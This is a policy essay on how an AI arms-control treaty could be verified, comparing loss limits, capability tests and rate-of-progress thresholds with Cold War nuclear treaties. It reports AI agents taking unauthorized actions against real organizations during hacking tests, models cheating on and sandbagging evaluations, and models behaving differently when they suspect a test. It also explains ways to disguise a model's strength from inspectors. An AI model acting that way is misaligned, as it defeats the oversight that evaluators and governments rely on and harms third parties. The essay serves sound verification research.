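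Kaplan's worry about riskier training follows from the same gap. Under a cap, companies would do more reinforcement learning, and a badly designed training environment can reward behavior nobody wants. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, says Anthropic has thousands of these environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Companies were already expanding reinforcement learning quickly without a cap, so a cap might add little.

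### Units and test texts

Each company divides text into tokens with its own program, called a tokenizer, so two models that predict equally well can have different losses per token. For example, two models might each compress a 1,000-byte text to 500 bits. If model A's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and model B's splits it into 320, model A's loss is 2 bits per token and model B's is about 1.56.

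| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Bits per token | 500 ÷ 250 = 2.0 | 500 ÷ 320 ≈ 1.56 |
| Bits per byte | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 | 500 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 |

A limit of 1.8 bits per token would forbid model B but allow model A, although the two are equally good. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic is in model B's position because it uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any per-token limit.

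A developer could also evade such a limit easily. In the example, if model B's developer switched to model A's tokenizer, the reported loss would rise by 28 percent with no change in ability. By comparison, a year of OpenAI's recent progress lowers its loss by only about 17 percent, starting from 0.9. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve may not correct for this. If it doesn't, the curve could understate the improvement between those models.

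Measuring the loss per byte solves most of this problem. In reply to Davidmanheim's point, OpenAI employees said the adjustment isn't hard, and Ivanov made such an adjustment. A treaty would have to specify the adjustment, because bytes aren't neutral between languages either. The usual encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Chinese character, so both states' models need to be tested on the same text.

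The parties then have to agree on that text. The loss depends partly on how closely a model's training data resembles the test text, which is why Patel and Han used benchmarks instead of loss to compare models trained on different data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan makes a similar point about the two companies' published curves. Each company uses its own data and units, so a reader can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights.

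A shared test would remove much of this difficulty. Ivanov tried three data sets each of web text, code and miscellaneous material, and the choice of group made little difference to the result. Results from individual data sets agreed less well. A treaty should therefore use a broad mixture of data sets. The mixture would need to include Chinese text, which could change the ranking of American and Chinese models.

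### Making a strong model look weak

On most AI tests, developers want a good score and may cheat by training on the answers. If a treaty banned models with a loss below some limit, developers would want a bad score, which is easier to get. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model.

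A milder version would also work. Suppose a developer makes a model assign a probability of one in a billion to a token that accounts for 1 percent of the test text. Each occurrence has a loss of −ln(10⁻⁹) ≈ 20.7, which raises the average loss by about 0.2. That would hide more than a year of progress at OpenAI's recent rate.

An auditor who saw the loss on each token would spot this trick at once. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect subtler tricks and would have auditors read the pretraining code and data. Auditors could also train the model further to bring out abilities the company had concealed.

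Even with full access, an auditor couldn't easily tell whether some changes to training were cheating. A company might train its model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, because that works better, and the model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction might then get worse. Davidmanheim still considers pretraining loss harder to manipulate than most alternatives, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages performance on a known test. A treaty has to plan for such sabotage when the opponent is a state.

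### Overhang and the case for a limit

A loss limit would stop companies from training better base models but not from discovering how to train them. This could create an overhang, which is progress that builds up unused during a limit and that somebody can release quickly when the limit ends. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also raised this problem.

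Suppose developers respect a limit of 0.80 for a year while their researchers find improvements worth 0.156. Once the limit ended, the next large training run could reach about 0.64. It would pass in one step through the whole range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities, and developers would have no intermediate models to learn from. The real jump might be smaller, because research would probably go more slowly if nobody could test ideas at full scale. If gw is right about OpenAI, the company's 2026 figures show the effect of releasing a two-year backlog.

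Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, accept all of this and still favor the limit. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the damage from faster progress afterwards outweighs the benefit of the delay. Governments might also lift the limit gradually, or never lift it. Other ways of slowing AI have the same problem, since a company that has cut its research computing can restore it, and one that delays releasing its models has stronger models it can release later. They think a loss limit would create slightly less overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because post-training could continue.

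In reply to the other objections, they say that outsiders would probably notice blatant gaming, and the companies could then amend the standard. They acknowledge that the limit is incomplete because it doesn't cover post-training, but say it would still slow one source of progress and could lead to further rules. They like the limit less than other proposals for slowing AI, and would like it much better if it also restricted research on pretraining methods.

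Their most serious concession is that the limit might not work for long. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That system could probably then build more capable AI without breaking the limit.

The argument is reasonably convincing for companies under one government. A limit that slows progress by a quarter or more, as Ivanov's range implies, gains time, and a regulator can fix loopholes as they appear. The argument is weaker for a treaty, because an amendment needs the consent of the party exploiting the loophole, and a state can withdraw and use its whole backlog whenever it chooses. Theft is another risk. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that if China stole the accumulated methods, the American companies' restraint would probably end suddenly.

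### What a foreign inspector would need

Measuring the loss is the easy part, because it takes little computation. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 2, an inspector needs about 150,000 independent tokens to measure the average to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence. Tokens in the same document aren't independent, so the real number would be higher, but still small. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token, so testing a model with a trillion weights on 150,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹² × 150,000 = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. One H100 at 40 percent utilization could do that in about 13 minutes. The inspector would need several dozen chips only because the weights don't fit on one.

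The test text should be new, because a government that knew it in advance could train its model to predict that text badly. The developer could first commit to a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, and the two sides could then choose material written after the commitment. The model would run on hardware that both sides trust, with a program that reports only whether the loss is above the limit. States may insist on disclosing no more than this. Pachocki acknowledges, for example, that publishing the figures gives OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

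The inspector still has to confirm that the file is the right base model, because a government could hand over an early checkpoint, a smaller model or one it had altered to predict badly. To rule that out, the inspector has to connect the file to the training run that produced it. Re-running parts of the training log, as in compute accounting, could do this, but the method isn't ready.

The inspector also has to look for disguises, which requires access to the training code and data and permission to train a copy of the model further. Companies have begun to give some outsiders this kind of access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's, and would like legislation to require them. But a state that admits a rival's inspectors takes a much larger risk than a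 company that admits evaluators from its own country, because the rival could use what its inspectors learned about training methods.

Finally, the inspector would have to know that no better model existed. They would never get to test a low-loss model trained on undeclared chips, so a loss limit requires the same chip registry and workload checks as a compute limit, plus the loss test itself.

The access that makes a loss limit verifiable would also let an inspector test dangerous capabilities directly. With the model already running on trusted hardware, the inspector could give it tasks in hacking or biology and see whether it succeeded. Measuring the loss would still reveal less about a state's most sensitive skills, and both sides could calculate the loss in the same way.

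## Testing dangerous capabilities directly

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example in hacking, biology or AI research. A treaty that regulated capability would ban models that can do certain things, or allow them only under agreed safeguards. Inspectors would give each model tasks to check what it can do.

Chip counts, FLOP limits and loss limits each miss some kind of progress, but a capability test can register all of it. A score can rise because of a larger training run, better data, distillation, post-training or new tools, so a developer can't escape a limit on scores by switching from one to another. A test would have ranked OpenAI's o3 above GPT-4.5, which pretraining loss did not. Scher and Thiergart think tests could also ease a race between governments, because each could see that the other was moving as slowly as it had promised.

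They set three conditions for a test that a rival state could rely on. Inspectors have to test the real model, both sides have to be able to keep their secrets, and the test has to bring out what the model can really do. They consider the first two engineering problems with known solutions in principle, and the third a long scientific project.

### Confirming that the model is the real one

A government could give inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses. To catch this, inspectors can compare the cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, of the two models. A hash is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes.

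The fingerprint has to come from a machine that the government can't rig, such as an Nvidia chip with Confidential Computing. This feature creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved. During the test, the environment calculates a fingerprint of the weights and the code that runs them, then signs it with the chip's secret key. Inspectors later request a signed fingerprint from the machines that serve users or the army. If the two match, the same model is running. To link the model to a declared training run, inspectors can repeat the last part of the run and compare the fingerprint of the resulting weights with that of the tested model's weights.

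In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected this to take one to four years to develop. Back then, Nvidia's feature worked on only one chip at a time, but the weights of a top open model now fill the memory of about 13 H100s. Nvidia also hadn't designed the feature to resist advanced physical attacks, which a state could carry out on chips in its own buildings.

A matching fingerprint proves only that two files are identical, and any routine update breaks the match. Developers often change a model between the version they give outside testers and the version they release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a secure record of every change, which would let inspectors confirm that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. But fine-tuning can add a great deal of ability with little compute and only a slight change to the weights. A developer can also make a model more capable by connecting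 it to better software, which leaves the fingerprint of the weights unchanged.

The method also assumes that models stop learning before anyone uses them. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford research group AIGI, describes the current sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A model that kept learning from its work would need a new test after each significant update.

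Neither the environment nor the fingerprint can reveal a model that a government never declared. Scher and Thiergart would look for such models with ordinary intelligence work. Outsiders may notice a powerful system if a state uses it widely in its economy or armed forces. They are less likely to notice one used only for AI research or hacking, two of the uses a rival would fear most. A capability limit therefore still needs a chip registry and workload checks.

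### Keeping the test secure for both sides

The state being tested wants to protect its model's weights, and the inspectors want to protect their questions, because a government that knew them could train its model to fail. A trusted execution environment can keep both the weights and the questions secret.

This works best for a fixed list of questions. A thorough tester may want to train the model further or examine its internals, and the two sides would struggle to approve all the code for this in advance. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting human inspectors in a data center that both sides trust. They also imagine an "evaluations bot", an AI system that both governments build together and trust to run the tests without leaking anything. A state could also steal its rival's model and test it at home, which needs no cooperation but is a poor basis for a treaty.

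Even a developer that volunteers for testing may want to withhold much of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what it meant.

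Readers of that report have to trust METR's judgment. A rival government would have to trust an inspector in the same way, or see evidence that could help it catch up. A pass-or-fail result on a task avoids this dilemma, but only if the parties agree beforehand that the task is the right one.

Testers also have to protect outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests hacking ability with some safety filters off and access to the open internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models in July 2026, and in 10 of the runs an AI agent took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test the same month. If a model did this during a treaty inspection,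 each government could blame the other. Inspectors could cut the test off from the internet, but that would make it less realistic.

### Why a failed task proves little

Breaking into a well-defended practice network proves that a model has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may still have an ability that the testers missed. A test therefore can't prove that a capability is absent, which is what a government needs to show when it claims to comply.

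Testers can miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds in 1 percent of its attempts has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of failing 100 times in a row. Testers need about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success. A 1 percent success rate would be quite useful to an attacker who can try thousands of times.

More attempts don't help if the testers use the model badly. The result depends on the software around the model, the instructions it receives and the inference compute it is allowed. Axios reported that testers were already under pressure in mid-2026 from high compute costs and the pace of new models. A government that wanted to attack a power grid could give its model far more compute for that one operation than an inspector could use for the whole test. Somebody may also discover a better way to use the model after the inspectors leave. A treaty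 would therefore have to specify the tools and a generous minimum amount of compute, and let inspectors return with improved methods.

Successes also need checking, because models cheat. AISI uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its capability tests, and describes the detected rates as lower bounds. In one hacking test that was impossible because of a setup error, the model tried to reach AISI's own testing systems through an outside service. A model that gets the answer by cheating hasn't shown the skill the task was supposed to measure, though it may have shown another. Inspectors would have to check how the model reached its answer before accusing anyone of a violation.

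How close a test comes to the real danger depends on the field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats hacking as the easier case. Researchers can build a copy of a company's network and count how many steps of a 32-step attack a model completes. Even for hacking, the leading companies define danger differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes how much additional harm it would cause, so a model can cross one and not the other. Anthropic's February 2026 policy had no hacking threshold.

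Anterola and colleagues found no test of biological weapons capabilities that covered the whole path to an attack, was widely accepted by experts and was still hard enough for the best models. Questions about planning no longer challenged the models. On a harder test of practical virology, the best model scored about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. But a good score on a knowledge test doesn't establish that somebody could carry out the physical work.

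Anthropic's trials come closer, because they measure how much a model improves participants' written plans. Plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those written without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. Under a treaty limit of 2, Opus 4.5 would have complied by a margin of 0.03 that nobody could confirm.

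### Models that underperform on purpose

A model can also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI research from December 2025, reports that models could sometimes do this when prompted to. AISI had no evidence at that time of models doing it spontaneously.

The lack of spontaneous cases is reassuring for a company that tests its own product in good faith, but much less so under a treaty, where the government may want the model to fail and can train it to do so. Detecting this is an open research problem. AISI compared ten methods in a game where auditors looked for sandbagging models. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that testers have drawn out the full ability of a sufficiently advanced system.

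To fail tests but work normally elsewhere, a model has to tell the two situations apart, and recent models are good at suspecting a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitors that read an AI agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning, which might catch a model that planned to fail. AISI tracks what makes this kind of monitoring possible when it tests models before release. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that help overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

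An alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do, such as whether it breaks a rule when it has the chance, while a capability test examines what it can do when it tries. A model may recognize that its hacking skills are being tested and still do its best. If a model suspects during an alignment evaluation that it is being tested, that is therefore not evidence that it hides its skills. But it does mean that inspectors can't count on a model failing to notice a test, which would have been one of their few protections against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

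A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) describes how Anthropic checked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal states during behavioral audits, and an automated judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the choices changed, or in which direction.

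*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how Claude models behave when told they are being tested. peralice gave the models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 percent to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It measured willingness to cheat, and a similar test of ability would be more useful to a treaty drafter.

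Even cooperative experts can disagree about what such results mean. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. Two governments would have more reason than AISI and Anthropic to choose the explanation that suited them.

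OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats test awareness as a weakness of fixed tests and supplements them with monitoring during training and use. An inspector could similarly supplement capability tests by examining records of what a model accomplishes in actual use, where a government would lose the benefit of the model if the model held back. But those records contain the operational secrets a state would least like to share.

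### Running out of hard tasks

Testers also need tasks that the best models can't yet do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50 percent time horizon. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

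In early 2026 the tasks began to be too easy for the models. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the benchmark as "nearly saturated" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The benchmark had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they would take a person instead of timing someone. Joel Becker, also at METR, said in an interview for *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours.

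If a treaty had banned models with a horizon above 24 hours, Opus 4.6 would have complied on the central estimate, but a rival could have argued from the same data that it was far over the limit. The uncertainty was greatest for the strongest models, which are the ones a treaty would be meant to regulate.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they cost more. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs. A treaty body could afford these tests more easily than a nonprofit, but it would have more trouble with another problem Lee raises: long projects rarely have an agreed right answer.

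On November 20, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

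The update extends the range of the test but makes part of it depend on human graders. Choosing a good research direction is one of the skills an AI system would need to automate AI research. Under a treaty, American and Chinese graders might disagree in good faith about whether a model had this skill, and a computer couldn't settle the disagreement.

### How a capabilities index works

No single benchmark stays useful for long, so researchers combine many into a capabilities index. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index appears in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They assume that each model has one number for its capability, and that each benchmark has one for its difficulty and one for its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. An S-shaped curve connects them:

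expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer then searches for the numbers that best fit all the known scores. The table shows what the formula gives for two invented benchmarks with a slope of 1.

| Model's capability | Score on an easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Score on a hard benchmark (difficulty 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 50% |

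The two stronger models score almost the same on the easy benchmark, as do the two weaker models on the hard one. Because the middle model has a usable score on both, the index can place all three on one scale. Ho and colleagues did this for about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, using only existing results. The index can still compare models after they score near the maximum on one benchmark, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

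A single number suits a treaty limit, but it can hide the danger the treaty is meant to address. If a government trained a model to be outstanding at virology and ordinary at everything else, the model's average over 40 benchmarks would hardly change. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number oversimplifies, that developers can train for particular benchmarks, and that scores vary with how testers run the model. Under a treaty, developers could also lower a model's index score by making it fail a few benchmarks on purpose.

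The choice of benchmarks also changes the score. Anthropic's version of the index uses a different set of benchmarks from Epoch's, so its figures aren't comparable with the public ones. The parties to a treaty would have to agree on the list and renegotiate it whenever the benchmarks became too easy.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody has a scale on which one extra point always means the same amount of extra capability, as one extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. A small step on a benchmark may be a large gain in practice, or the reverse. Scores can still put models in roughly the right order, so the parties can tell that a new model is stronger than one they have already accepted, but not how much stronger.

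### The model exists before the test

Testers can only examine a model after somebody has trained it. If it turns out to be too dangerous, the violation has already happened, and the model is a file that the government can copy.

Barnett points out that the inspectors' job becomes much harder at that point. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the weights of a top open model. A banned model of that size could therefore run on a cluster that no inspector would visit.

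Ordering the government to delete the model wouldn't solve this, because the government couldn't prove that it had done so. Even tamper-proof records of the training run would leave doubt, since someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware, and the developer could do this most easily. Barnett would monitor everything the developer of a dangerous model runs, but concedes that a copy might have been moved elsewhere before the monitoring began. A model that automates AI research would be especially hard to give up, because it would be very valuable and its danger would be less obvious.

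Inspectors could reduce the problem by testing checkpoints during training, as the MIRI draft allows for medium-sized runs, and stopping the run early. But skills that developers add in post-training don't appear in an early checkpoint, so the parties would have to stop runs well below the dangerous level. Barnett doubts that anyone can say where that level is, because benchmarks often miss important abilities and researchers don't know how to convert a score into an amount of risk.

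Capability tests are therefore more useful for controlling what a developer does next than for undoing what it has already done. A treaty could make a larger training run, or wider use of a model, conditional on the existing model's test results. Testing would then happen before the most dangerous model exists, as long as capability doesn't jump too far in one step.

### Limiting the rate of progress

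A limit on how fast capability rises is one way to guard against such a jump, and it doesn't require the parties to agree on which level of capability is dangerous. Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that a model would cross if it made AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months. They derived it from the published policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as the least demanding rule that all three had in effect accepted.

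To apply it, they take a company's new model and one released at least three months earlier, and divide the difference in their index scores by the time between releases. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, a score of 161 on its own index. Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, had scored 145.

recent rate: (161 − 145) ÷ 134 × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year

earlier trend: (138 − 122) ÷ 357 × 365 ≈ 16.4 points a year

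The earlier trend uses Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The ratio is about 2.7, so Mythos Preview didn't cross the fivefold threshold. It did exceed twice the trend, the multiple in Anthropic's own policy, but that policy also requires that automated research be a plausible cause. A fivefold threshold triggers too late for a treaty meant to prevent surprises, because a developer has to make 15 months of normal progress in three months to cross it. A threshold near twice the trend would suit the treaty better, though it would produce more false alarms.

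Rates of progress can be measured more reliably than levels of capability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the error cancels when one model is compared with another. Ho and colleagues also found, in simulated data, that their index could reliably detect a doubling of the speed of progress within two to three months.

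Lewis's objection is stronger here, because a rate requires equal steps on the scale to mean equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this for METR's measure with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, the scale was close to even. This supports using the scale to compare current models, whose horizons are much longer than 30 minutes, as long as METR can keep measuring those horizons.

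A government could also manipulate the timing. Anterola and colleagues note that a company might delay a release to stay under the threshold, and that outside auditors might then have to measure models before release. A state that kept its models secret could use a series of old ones to report steady progress. A limit on speed also permits any level of capability that a developer reaches slowly enough, so a treaty meant to rule out some level would also need a limit on the level itself.

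The rate rule also measures only past progress, as its designers acknowledge. Developers made the measured gain before the new model could help them, so the next gain may come faster. A treaty would have to state in advance what happens when the rule is triggered, such as an immediate halt to larger training runs. Otherwise, developers would already be using the new model to build its successor while negotiators bargained over a response.

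## Arms treaties that counted what could be seen

Governments faced the same choice about what to regulate in treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. When they limited something countable, they tended to shift their effort to whatever the treaty didn't count. How much uncertainty about compliance they accepted depended on politics as well as on monitoring instruments.

### The 1963 ban and underground tests

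In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with more than twice the expected force, and its fallout gave 23 Japanese fishermen radiation sickness. Public alarm about fallout led the United States and the Soviet Union to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests. Both could easily detect explosions in the open air. Underground tests were harder to identify because their seismometer readings could resemble those of earthquakes, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site to check.

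*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Each number reflected a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures, and the treaty they signed that August left out underground tests.

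Both countries then moved their testing underground. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, credits the 1963 treaty with removing a major environmental hazard, but finds that testing did not decline and that new types of warheads were not limited. The location of a test was a good proxy for fallout but a poor one for the arms race. Governments didn't adopt a ban on all tests until 1996, and that treaty relies on a worldwide monitoring network. Australia alone hosts 21 of the network's facilities, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*.

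### SALT I: launchers and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972. Both superpowers wanted to restrain a costly arms race, and some American officials feared that a surprise attack could destroy US land-based missiles. The agreement limited launchers, which are the silos that hold intercontinental missiles and the launch tubes on submarines. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the ceilings as 1,054 silos and 710 tubes for the United States, and 1,618 silos and 950 tubes for the Soviet Union.

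Satellites could photograph a silo but not the warheads inside it. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which draws on a State Department history, describes intensive research into ways to check compliance with an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide its weapons from that monitoring.

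Verification wasn't the only reason for counting launchers. The United States led in multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. According to *SALT II*, an official history from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviet Union received higher launcher ceilings to offset American advantages in warheads, MIRVs and accuracy. The agreement limited none of the three and allowed both sides to modernize their missiles.

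The Soviet Union then fitted its own missiles with MIRVs. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) attributes the growth in warheads on Soviet land-based missiles to MIRVs. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the Soviet Union had 2,550 strategic warheads at the end of 1972 and 9,997 at the end of 1985. They assume missiles carried full loads, so their figures may be too high. But the Pentagon's lower public estimates show a similar rise, to 7,000 at the start of 1981, compared with Norris and Cochran's 7,488.

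The change mattered because one missile could now threaten several silos. A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one silo, so an attacker uses up at least as many missiles as it destroys. The Soviet SS-18 could carry up to ten warheads. The Soviet Union eventually deployed 308 of them, which filled less than a fifth of its permitted silos but could carry 3,080 warheads, almost three for every American silo.

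The Pentagon history concludes that SALT "exacerbated" the arms race because it did not restrict MIRVs or modernization. This is hard to establish, because the United States put its first MIRVed missiles on alert in August 1970, almost two years before the agreement, and without a treaty both sides might have built more launchers as well as more warheads. Officials also disagreed about the danger. In the early 1970s, the US military chiefs considered a Soviet first strike on the land-based missiles extremely unlikely. It is safer to conclude that the agreement capped the number of launchers but allowed continued growth in what those launchers carried, which worried American planners most.

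A chip registry has the same weakness, since better training methods increase what each chip can produce. The superpowers capped their total strategic warheads and let inspectors check them on site only in 1991, when they signed START I, 19 years after SALT I.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. It was meant to restrain the development of powerful new warheads. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and seismometers outside the testing country could estimate it.

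van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the negotiators arrived at that number. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. The secretary of defense then insisted on at least 150. Seismometers could readily monitor all three limits, so van der Vink and Paine think the Americans probably chose the highest because it interfered least with their own weapons program.

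The limit took effect almost two years after the signing. Until then both countries could test larger weapons, and the United States tested designs with roughly two to seven times the permitted yield. The director of an American weapons laboratory later testified that these tests had supplied enough data to certify the next generation of warheads. Developers would have a similar reason to rush through their largest training runs if an AI treaty left a long gap between its signing and the start of its limits.

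Compliance depended on converting seismic waves into yield. Analysts measured an explosion's seismic magnitude and used a formula of the form

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction,

where A and B come from past tests of known yield. American analysts had derived theirs mainly from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly, so the same explosion looks larger there. The correction can be big. When analysts applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons.

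In 1977 an Air Force review panel agreed that Soviet tests needed such a correction. But it adopted only about half the value the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet explosions. Legal tests near the limit could therefore look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The random error caused a separate argument. Analysts described their estimates as accurate within a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1-in-40 chance of being measured at 150 or lower, and that a cheater couldn't make the error fall in its favor.

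Repeated cheating would have been even harder to hide. If the Soviet Union had conducted ten tests of 200 kilotons, the random error in their average would have shrunk to a factor of 2^(1/√10) ≈ 1.25, so the average reading would very likely have fallen between 160 and 250 kilotons, above the limit. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that shifts every reading the same way, which is why the site correction mattered so much.

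Most of the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union complied with the 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, and that about as many American tests did when analysts used the same methods. This would be expected if both sides tested up to the limit, since about half the estimates for a test of exactly 150 kilotons will be too high. In *Physics Today*, Evernden and Marsh blamed errors in yield estimates for false claims of cheating.

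The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* took the opposite view, arguing that most of the suspicious tests came from one site and that the Carter administration had used the correction to explain away violations. Its critics weren't all independent of one another, because van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study. But Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American nuclear weapons and had no obvious reason to favor the Soviet Union, also found a pattern consistent with compliance.

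The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with CORRTEX, which measures a bomb's yield by how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby. Soviet scientists watched a demonstration in Nevada in 1988. CORRTEX reportedly measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit, although US officials said the explosion had been below it. Any instrument will sometimes give a reading above a limit when the true value is just below it. The treaty's negotiators had partly foreseen this and allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

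### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable

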